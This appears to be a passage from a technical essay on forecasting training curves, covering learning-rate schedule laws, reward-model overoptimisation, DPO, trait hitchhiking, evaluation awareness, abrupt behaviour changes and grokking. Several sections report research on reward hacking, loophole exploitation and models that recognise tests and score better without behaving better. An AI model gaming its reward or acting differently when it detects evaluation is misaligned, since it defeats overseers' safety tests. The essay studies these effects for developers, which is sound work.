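Some coefficients change because the developer planned it. Most pretraining runs raise the learning rate over a warm-up period and lower it later. Suppose the running example raises the learning rate steadily from zero to its peak over the first 50 steps. The average learning rate in the record is then half the peak. If progress is proportional to the learning rate, the gain per step just after warm-up would be twice the average in the record, and a straight line through the record would underestimate it by a factor of two for this reason alone.

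Lowering the learning rate has another effect, which a model with one weight can illustrate. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 k w^2$, with curvature $k$, and let each gradient contain random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The weight then never settles at zero. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the noise keeps the average loss at about

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4}$$

Halving the learning rate $\eta$ halves the excess loss caused by noisy updates. Along a direction with curvature $k$, the loss takes about $1/(2\eta k)$ steps to approach its new level, so directions with little curvature respond slowly. A loss curve can therefore drop late in training because the updates have become less noisy, without any unusual learning.

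Tissue and colleagues proposed a loss curve that takes the schedule as an input:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

Here $S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates up to step $s$. It replaces the number of steps, so a step at half the learning rate counts half as much. The term $S_2$ accounts for reductions in the learning rate. A reduction of size $\Delta$ contributes almost nothing at first and about $1{,}000\,\Delta\,(1-0.999^n)$ after $n$ steps. This gradual build-up reflects the paper's observation that the loss lags behind changes in the learning rate.

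For a model with 594 million weights and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, they obtained

$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2$$

Under this formula, a run at the peak learning rate has a loss of 2.744 at step 54,000. If the rate stays constant, the loss falls to 2.737 by step 60,000. If the developer instead lowers the rate steadily to zero over those 6,000 steps, the loss falls to 2.672. This improvement is eleven times as large, and a curve fitted only to the first 54,000 steps would miss nearly all of it.

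Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then used it to predict the loss in runs of 60,000 steps under schedules not used in the fit, including one that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. The average error was about 0.2 per cent, or roughly 0.005 at a loss of 2.7, which is much smaller than the effect of the final learning-rate decay.

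If the learning rate has been constant so far, $S_2$ has been zero throughout, and the record contains no information about $C$, however many measurements it includes. The developer then has to take $C$ from another run, or start a branch from a checkpoint and lower the learning rate there.

### A better law for the effect of decay

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, examined what happens after a single sharp cut. They lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 at step 8,000 and compared the loss with that of a run at the old rate, matched by the sum of learning rates. The extra reduction in loss rose towards 0.09 and levelled off, but more slowly than an exponential would. They therefore used a power law for this build-up:

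$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1+S_W)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\big(C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)+1\big)^{-\beta}\right]$$

In this formula, $S_W$ is the sum of learning rates during warm-up, $S_1$ is the sum over the steps after warm-up, and $S_k(t)$ is the sum from step $k$ to step $t$. Each cut in the learning rate lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the size of the cut, and the bracket rises from near 0 towards 1 as the effect builds up.

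The researchers fitted the law to three runs of up to 24,000 steps and tested it on different schedules, some of them 72,000 steps long. Its mean errors were 0.0039, 0.0038 and 0.0053 for models with 25, 100 and 400 million weights. The law from Tissue and colleagues had errors of 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 on the same tests. Three seeds of the smallest model gave losses with a standard deviation of about 0.001, so both laws' errors were larger than the variation between seeds.

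Luo and colleagues also used their law to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. Models trained with that schedule reached a final loss more than 0.02 lower than with a cosine schedule. This is a harder test of the law than predicting the loss for ordinary schedules, because such a search tends to pick schedules whose loss the law underestimates. They proved that the same search applied to the earlier law leads to a poor schedule.

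The law's own parameters are constant only within limits. They depend on the batch size, and the law fits less well at higher peak learning rates, with $R^2$ falling from 0.9975 at 0.0003 to 0.9940 at 0.0006. Luo and colleagues also report slight deviations on long runs, and suggest that one reason may be the assumption that the effect of cutting the learning rate does not depend on earlier learning rates.

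Their theoretical analysis shows a limitation of the linear-dynamics model. They derived a very similar law for a quadratic loss, whose curvature never changes, but it lacks the factor $\eta_k^{-\gamma}$, which is needed to fit real runs. They suspect that changing the learning rate also changes the curvature around the weights. If so, part of the formula describes parameters that shift in response to training, averaged over the fitted runs.

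Other researchers have extended the approach. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) fitted a related law to one run with a stepped learning-rate schedule, and used it to predict the loss under a schedule that holds the rate steady before lowering it, for models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) added the batch size. For plain gradient descent, its theory describes a schedule by the sum of the learning rates and the ratio of batch size to learning rate. Raising the batch size should therefore have much the same effect on the loss as lowering the learning rate, for the same sum of learning rates.

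### When the input itself responds to training

A planned learning rate may not describe how strongly training changes the model. An update of a given size matters less if the weights are already large. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, therefore divide the learning rate by the size of the weight matrix $W$:

$$\eta^{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|W\|}$$

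where $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the learning rate stays at 0.0002 while the norm grows from 100 to 150, the effective rate falls by a third, although the developer has changed no setting.

To test whether this ratio governs the loss, the researchers trained models with very different learning rates and weight norms but the same effective rate at every step. In 26 comparisons on models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, the loss curves differed by a median of 0.0025 and never by more than 0.005 on average. In one of these set-ups, changing only a random seed produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016.

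They then fitted a loss law to runs without Hyperball, a method that holds the weight norm constant, and applied it to runs with Hyperball. The law stayed accurate when its input was the effective learning rate, but its prediction error was 12.9 times as large when its input was the ordinary learning rate. The law, whose parameters were constant, failed in the second case because the ordinary learning rate left out a quantity that differed between the two kinds of run.

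Removing one normalisation step from the model raised the average difference between the curves from 0.0023 to 0.0052, and holding the scaling factors fixed in the remaining steps raised it to 0.0184. Very rapid changes in the learning rate and norm also made the match worse. Liu and colleagues cannot yet explain why the effective rate works so well.

Their law can also explain why runs that control the weight norm sometimes have a higher loss at first than runs that don't, but later reach a lower one. A record that ends before this reversal would be misleading. The researchers reproduced the reversal by controlling the norm directly.

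The effective rate is harder to use in a forecast than a planned schedule. The developer knows the scheduled learning rate for step 1,000 in advance, and an error in the forecast loss at step 500 does not change it. Unless something fixes the weight norm, its future value depends on later training, so the developer has to predict the norm as well as the loss. These laws also all concern pretraining loss on data from a fixed source. In reinforcement learning, a model's progress changes its training data, much as it changed the candidates in the judging loop.

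When a coefficient changes during training, the developer can write an equation for the change, as with $K = 2f$, or remeasure the coefficient at intervals. Remeasuring would have helped most in the judging runs that split by seed. It would have revealed a change in the sign of the agreement within about a round, but too late for a forecast made after the first round.

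## When more pressure on a proxy lowers the true score

To find out when a proxy score stops tracking the true score, researchers have to measure both over a wide range of optimisation pressure. This is expensive if the true score comes from people, because each level of pressure needs many human judgements.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the method that later studies have built on. They replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its score as the true score. They used the gold model to score pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both scores, scaled so that the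 starting model averaged 0 and gold scores had a standard deviation of 1.

They applied the pressure in two ways. The first was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model's weights stay fixed, the model writes $n$ answers to each question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second was reinforcement learning with the proxy score as the reward. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

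One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). But scores on a single question are erratic, and the top answer of 30,000 had a higher gold score than "A sponge". The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

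### Two laws and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling the divergence has a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for the two methods. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

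$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, and the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1},\qquad R = \beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Take best-of-$n$ sampling with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and compare the true score with a straight line that has the right starting slope:

| Samples $n$ | $d$ | True score | Straight line |
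|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.16 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

At two samples, the line is only 0.05 above the true score. Where the true score peaks, the line is twice as high, and at $d = 4$ it predicts a gain of 4 when the true gain is zero.

A developer who knows the law can predict the true score better than by extending a straight line, but finding the peak from early data is still very hard. Suppose they measure the true score at $n = 2$ and $n = 4$ and solve for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Perfect measurements would put the peak at 147 samples. An error of 0.03 in the score at $n = 4$, about one standard error for 1,100 independent answers, moves the estimated peak to about 136,000 samples if the measured score is too high, or to 23 if it is too low.

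The peak for reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to the coefficients because it depends on their ratio exponentially. With $\alpha/\beta = 3$, the KL divergence at the peak is $e^4$, or about 55. Increasing the ratio by 10 per cent, to 3.3, raises the divergence to 99, an increase of about 80 per cent. The same change would raise the divergence at the best-of-$n$ peak by only 21 per cent.

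The error is smaller when measured in training steps, because Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of steps when nothing penalises it, which makes $d$ roughly proportional to steps. Suppose a developer has run 50 of a planned 1,000 steps against a reward model and the divergence is 0.25, so $d$ is 0.5 now and will be 10 at the end. With a ratio of 3, the true score peaks at step 739. With a ratio of 3.3, it peaks at step 997, so the developer could safely finish the run. If the two curves are scaled to agree at step 50, they differ over those first 50 steps by at most 0.8 per cent of the gain at step 50. By step 1,000, the higher curve is about a third above the lower one.

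Early data therefore show how fast the true score is rising but contain almost no information about where it will start to fall. The ceiling of a saturating curve is similarly hard to estimate from early data, but overestimating it only wastes compute. A developer who overestimates the distance to the peak may train past it and make the model worse.

The calculation also assumes that the law holds in the first 50 steps, and it probably doesn't. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at the starting point, so it is likely to be wrong nearby. Short records fall in this region, where the formula is least reliable. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

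### What the laws have predicted, and why the score turns

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-$n$ law using data up to 1,000 samples, a divergence of about 6, and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000 samples, a divergence of about 10. The new scores followed the law. This was an advance prediction, but it extended only 30 per cent beyond the record in terms of $d$. If the real coefficients were similar to those in the worked example, the record also already included the peak, so the test covered only the continuation of a decline, which is much easier to predict than where a decline will start.

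Other reward models are a better source of information about the peak, because the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every size, which leaves only $\beta$ to estimate. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, so a developer might be able to find the turning point on a small model and apply it to a larger one. The evidence for this is weak because it covers only two sizes in one setting, and the developer would still have to optimise the small model past its peak.

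Why does the true score fall at all? Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain it. Suppose the proxy equals the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected true score of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the true score, the true score rises by 0.67 for each gain of 1 in the proxy, so it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in the true score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a proxy that favours long answers can push the language model to write answers longer than any in the training data, at lengths where more words no longer help.

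This explains why one coefficient is much harder to estimate than the other. The loss from random error is present from the start, so it can be measured from even a short record of both scores. Unfamiliar answers are rare until the model has moved some distance from its starting point, so a short record holds little evidence about $\beta$. The researchers also warn that their laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that kind of reward hacking could begin suddenly.

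Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, and the developer still has to know when to stop. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run looks more promising. If the developer does this at $k$ equally spaced points, the law becomes

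$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha + \beta\log k - \beta\log d)$$

and the peak moves $k$ times as far out. With $\alpha/\beta = 3$ and four rounds, it would be at $d = 30$ instead of 7.4. But the derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. The researchers did not test either assumption, and the formula has to fail for large $k$, when each round becomes so short that it falls in the region where the law is unreliable.

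### Other methods, same shape

The true score can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights that summarised Reddit posts. The true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

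All three methods overoptimised. When the researchers allowed a large divergence, the model typically peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, trained with a method called IPO, showed little or no decline. For DPO, the training loss and the model's accuracy at ranking answer pairs had little relation to the win rate, so a developer monitoring them would not have seen the decline.

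Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to gaps in the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one judgement that A is better than B and another that B is better than A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable. A model that gives A and B equally often achieves this, but so does one that always gives C, which does not appear in the data. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the loss leaves much undetermined.

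The reinforcement-learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ had a similar error. The choice between them hardly matters when the data cover a full rise and fall, but it matters a great deal when the record is short. For example, the run with $\alpha/\beta = 3$ peaks at step 739, but fitting the quadratic $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ to its exact scores at steps 25 and 50 gives a curve that peaks at step 92. A developer who assumed the quadratic would stop far too early.

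The pattern also appears with rubric rewards, where a judge marks each answer against a list of written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run on medical questions in which the proxy and the score on a separate, harder benchmark rose together until about step 240, when the benchmark score peaked at 31.2 per cent. By step 600 the proxy had risen from about 60 to 72 per cent, but the benchmark score had fallen to about 28 per cent. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. A developer who saw only the first 200 steps of the medical run could reasonably have concluded that the proxy was sound.

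The shape is common, but its coefficients may not carry over from one setting to another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that studies of reward hacking differ so much in their tasks, judges and measures that they support shared mechanisms of failure rather than a single universal law. A developer can expect a peak based on this literature, but needs runs much like their own to predict where it will occur.

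### How much pressure the preference data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found this in general, and also that reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but their coefficients did not follow a clean rule as the dataset grew. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. True scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true score satisfies

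$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound depends on the smaller of two limits on how many answers the developer can usefully choose between. The best of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Picking the best of $e^K$ answers takes a divergence of roughly $K$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the developer knows nothing about the rest.

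Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow like $\log(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons would then add only 2.3 to the safe divergence, but for best-of-$n$ sampling this allows about ten times as many samples. The extra gain is small, however. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound by 37 per cent.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The researchers trained each proxy on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks with an $R^2$ of 0.992, and a curve in $\log M$ had 0.990, so the data barely distinguish the two. Curves proportional to $\sqrt M$ and $M$ fitted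 much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571.

The researchers fitted the height of the peak but not its location. The budget rule is about the location, so it is still a theoretical result. Their search also stopped at 8,192 samples, a divergence of about 8, while $\log M$ for the largest dataset is 12.6. Unless $p$ is small, the turning point that the rule implies would have been out of range. They did not test human preferences or train a language model against the proxies.

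The theory also does not explain why the true score falls, because its bound rises with $K$ and then stays flat. To show that a developer can get close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected true score given all the comparisons. Under their assumptions, the average true score of any policy then equals its average proxy score, so optimising this proxy further can never reduce the average true score. On this account, a shortage of data limits the gain, and the true score falls because the trained reward model summarises its data poorly. That seems to me the more hopeful reading for developers, since a better reward model could in principle remove the decline without new comparisons, but it rests on very idealised assumptions.

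### Traits that the reward never mentions

So far the true score has been something the proxy was meant to measure. Training can also change traits that the reward has nothing to do with. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with a version of Price's equation that applies to answers instead of weights. Give each answer $y$ a fixed trait score $s(y)$, and let $\omega_t(y) = \pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)$ be the factor by which a training step changes its probability. The average trait level $T$ then changes by

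$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

If 30 per cent of answers have the trait and a training step makes those answers 10 per cent more probable on average, the share with the trait rises to 33 per cent. A trait spreads if it is common among the answers that training favours, whatever the reason training favours them.

The test used a model with 0.5 billion weights that learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint naming one option, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When the hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. The sum of the covariances over 100 steps matched the measured change to within 0.033.

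In a simulation in the same paper, each possible answer had a hidden quality that determined its reward, and a trait correlated with that quality. The trait rose during training when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. Because the training algorithm never used the trait, the expected reward curve was the same in both cases. A developer therefore could not tell from the curve which way the trait was moving, however long the record.

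Soubki and colleagues call their equation an accounting mechanism and not a forecast, because computing $\omega_t$ requires the next checkpoint. Still, a trait's initial correlation with reward hints at which way the trait will change. When they tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-weight model, those initially correlated with high reward generally became more active, and those correlated with low reward became less active. But the changes levelled off after 3 to 5 of the 20 steps, while accuracy on the training problems continued to improve. A developer who assumed that the features would keep changing as accuracy improved would have overestimated the changes.

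### Evaluation awareness

Some traits affect the measurements themselves. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may lead it to behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. A record of only the reward, meaning the model's scores on its training tasks, would not have included these figures, so a developer could have forecast the reward perfectly and still missed the tenfold rise.

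The run does not seem to have been a fluke. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that o3 and newer OpenAI models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen as capabilities-focused reinforcement learning continued. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

Public models let outsiders examine separate stages of training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used another model to flag answers that showed awareness of a test. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, the share of flagged answers rose from 0.9 per cent after pretraining to 3.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8 per cent after preference training and 6.1 per cent in the final reasoning model. Nearly all of the flags were for weak or ambiguous signs, and the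 7-billion-weight version showed no clear rise after fine-tuning. The Alignment Forum post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* adds that the fine-tuning data contained remarks about being tested, which makes the increase at that stage unsurprising. It says the further increase during RLVR still needs explaining.

Counting how often models remark on being evaluated may also miss some of their awareness. Heidari and colleagues could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations using the internal activity of each of the six models they studied, although at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal might partly reflect other differences between the prompts, but when the researchers strengthened it, the models they tested made such remarks more often.

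A developer can limit overoptimisation of a proxy by running independent safety tests throughout training and stopping when the results get worse. But if the model increasingly recognises those tests, its results can improve while its behaviour in ordinary use does not. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A safety score recorded during training is therefore hard to interpret without a record of evaluation awareness at the same checkpoints.

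## Abrupt changes in behaviour and whether they can be foreseen

A behaviour that is rare throughout a short record can take over soon afterwards. Suppose the developer in the running example finds that 1 per cent of answers exploit a loophole at step 0, 1.2 per cent at step 50 and 90 per cent at step 304. A single unchanging law can produce this rise, even though it looks like a break in the training process. A coarse score can also make gradual learning look abrupt, and sometimes the law that fitted the record stops applying. How likely the developer is to foresee the change depends on which of these is happening.

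### A smooth law that looks like a jump

The numbers above come from about the simplest case of reinforcement learning, in which a model chooses between two answers. Each answer has an adjustable score, $a$ or $b$, and the model picks the first answer with probability $p = e^a/(e^a+e^b)$. This rule is called a softmax policy. If the first answer earns $\Delta$ more reward and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward with learning rate $\eta$, then

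$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad c = 2\eta\Delta$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ is there because the model rarely tries a rare answer, so the gradient contains little credit for it. The other is there because changing the scores barely moves a probability that is close to zero. The single-weight loophole in the discussion of Price's equation followed the same law with $c = 1$. The time it takes to get from $p_0$ to $p$ is

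$$t = \frac{1}{c}\left[\frac{1}{1-u} - \frac{1}{u} + 2\ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]_{u=p_0}^{u=p}$$

The table compares this solution with a straight line through its values at times 0 and $20/c$.

| Time (units of $1/c$) | Share of answers | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 80 | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 95 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 108 | 49% | 2.3% |
| 121 | 90% | 2.5% |

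The share stays below 10 per cent for the first 95 units of time and then climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in the next 27. No law or parameter changes along the way. If the 50-step record covers the first 20 units, the line predicts 5.9 per cent at step 1,000, but the true share is 99.6 per cent.

A developer who knew the law could in principle predict the whole curve, because they would only need to estimate $p_0$ and $c$ from the record. But the rise from 1 to 1.24 per cent is hard to measure. With 10,000 independent answers at each end of the record, the estimated rise has a standard error of 0.15 points, more than half the rise. Reducing that error to a tenth of the rise takes about 375,000 answers at each end.

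The form of the law also depends on the training algorithm. With very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the growth rate to $c\,p^{3/2}(1-p)^{3/2}$. A behaviour that starts at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent then takes 3.2 times as long to reach half of all answers, compared with 9.4 times under the original law. With groups of 16, as in the runs by Khatri and colleagues, a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of answers is absent from 85 per cent of groups, and its early growth is closer to the original law.

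### When the score makes the jump

Suppose a test question needs ten tokens in a row and the marker accepts only a perfect answer. If the model gets each token right with probability $q$, independently of the others, its score is $q^{10}$. The score is 0.1 per cent at $q = 0.5$, 3 per cent at 0.7, 11 per cent at 0.8, 35 per cent at 0.9 and 90 per cent at 0.99. At $q = 0.5$, a test with a few hundred questions would probably record no correct answers, but a developer who logged $q$ would see steady improvement.

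Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the "emergent abilities" reported in large language models arise this way. According to Hong and Hong's summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer et al. found mostly smooth scaling when they replotted the results with continuous measures such as cross-entropy. They accepted that some jumps could still be genuine and encouraged researchers to look for them in the models' internal representations.

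This argument helps forecasting, because the developer can extrapolate the smooth quantity and convert the result at the end. The jump can still be harmful. If a ten-step attack works only when every step is right, its success rate rises sharply even if the curve for single steps is smooth. The conversion also magnifies errors. A forecast of $q$ between 0.88 and 0.92 gives a score between 28 and 43 per cent.

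Hong and Hong looked for a jump that could not be explained as a scoring artefact. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, with five seeds, and generated text at each checkpoint. They counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Between steps 230 and 250, the average length of correct words started to climb from about 1.5 characters towards 2.5, and the number of distinct wrong words peaked and then fell sharply. The loss curves stayed smooth. Hong and Hong argue that a scoring artefact could not make so many continuous measures change together.

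I find this unconvincing because the measures all depend on the same all-or-nothing score, which counts a word as correct only if every character is right. By default, the model also always wrote its most probable character, and that choice can flip when the probabilities change only slightly.

Their main statistic has a further problem. They split the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for rare random events, and they interpret a lower value as hidden order. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from about 1 to below 1, while the ratio for wrong words rose to about 1. But suppose each word is correct independently with probability $p$. Then

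$$D_{\text{correct}} = \frac{21\,p(1-p)}{21\,p} = 1-p,\qquad D_{\text{wrong}} = p$$

As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The swap therefore follows from the model getting more words right and requires no reorganisation. This calculation doesn't explain a brief reversal that Hong and Hong observed in the ratio for correct words, so something else may also be happening. They place the transition at steps 230 to 250 in some passages but describe step 300 as approaching it in another, so its timing is unclear. Logging the probability that the model gives to whole correct words would be a better test.

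### Breaks in scaling curves

Some curves bend sharply even on a continuous measure. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for them. With one break it reads

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

where $x$ is the amount of data, compute or training and $y$ is the error. Well below $d$, the bracket is close to 1 and the excess over the floor $a$ falls as a power law with exponent $c_0$. Well above $d$, the exponent is $c_0 + c_1$. The constant $f$ sets the width of the bend, and a small $f$ makes it sharp.

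The value of $f$ determines how much warning the early data contain. If $c_1 = 2$ and the record ends halfway to the break, the bracketed factor has by then reduced the excess error by 56 per cent for a gentle bend with $f = 1$, but by only 0.02 per cent for a sharp one with $f = 0.1$, which no realistic measurement would detect. At twice the break point, the sharp bend has cut the excess error to a quarter of what the original power law would give.

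Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on a small transformer learning to add four-digit numbers, averaging results over more than 1,000 seeds for each training set size. The error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 training examples. Their fit extrapolated well only if it included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the break point. The largest training set had 1,008 examples. So the successful forecast predicted how the steep fall would continue, using data that already included part of it.

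They then fitted the formula to noiseless points generated from it, to see what unlimited averaging would achieve. Even then the fit needed points up to about 415, almost exactly at the break. In exact arithmetic, a perfect record from before the break would determine all the constants. The simulation probably failed because a sharp break leaves too faint a trace in the earlier points for a fitting program to use, and a real record is much worse than a noiseless one.

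On a benchmark of scaling curves, the broken law gave the best extrapolation for 69 per cent of image tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks, compared with 14 and 10 per cent for the runners-up. The formula is useful, but nearly all of these tests used records that extended into the region around a break. Caballero and colleagues state that if another sharp break lies far enough beyond the data, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it. They also point out that data from before an old, sharp break are often useless for forecasting what comes after it, so only a short part of a long record may be usable.

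### Grokking

Grokking is a late jump from memorising examples to solving new ones. It is an extreme case in which a flat training record does not show whether learning has finished.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, giving it 30 per cent of the possible sums. The model memorised these in about 250 steps. Test accuracy first passed 50 per cent at step 8,900, on average over three seeds, and then went almost straight to 100 per cent. To a developer who stopped at step 5,000, the more than 4,000 steps since memorisation would have looked pointless.

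The delay depended strongly on weight decay. Yang fitted a power law in which the delay is proportional to weight decay raised to the power −1.23.

| Weight decay | Observed step | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 9,047 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 14,006 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 21,152 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 39,554 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 65,006 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 151,987 |
| 0 | none within 50,000 | never |

In the table, the fit is 26 per cent too low at 0.2 and 16 per cent too low at 0.7, although Yang describes it as good to about 10 per cent at every setting. Still, a developer with this law could estimate the delay at a new setting to within a factor of two. The information in the law, like that in a good prior, comes from runs that went further.

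The law is unlikely to hold generally. The delay fell from 8,900 steps to 1,250 when the network was given half of the sums instead of 30 per cent. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) looks for the smallest model in which all ten seeds generalise later than they memorise, so model size matters too. In a simplified setting, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds grokking without weight decay and attributes the delay to a combination of initialisation, signal strength, regularisation and the amount of data.

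A network can learn the useful feature almost completely while leftovers from fitting irrelevant details hold its test accuracy below the chosen threshold. Accuracy would then cross the threshold late even though the useful learning was gradual. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* warns that similar learning curves can have different causes, so a developer can't tell from the accuracy curve alone whether a hidden quantity is improving steadily.

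Averaging over seeds hides how abruptly a single run changes. In Yang's standard setting, the jump took a few hundred steps, while its timing varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 864 steps. The average curve would therefore rise more gently than any individual run. Smooth fits to seed averages, such as those for four-digit addition, do not show the jump that a developer with one large run will see.

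### When reward hacking takes over

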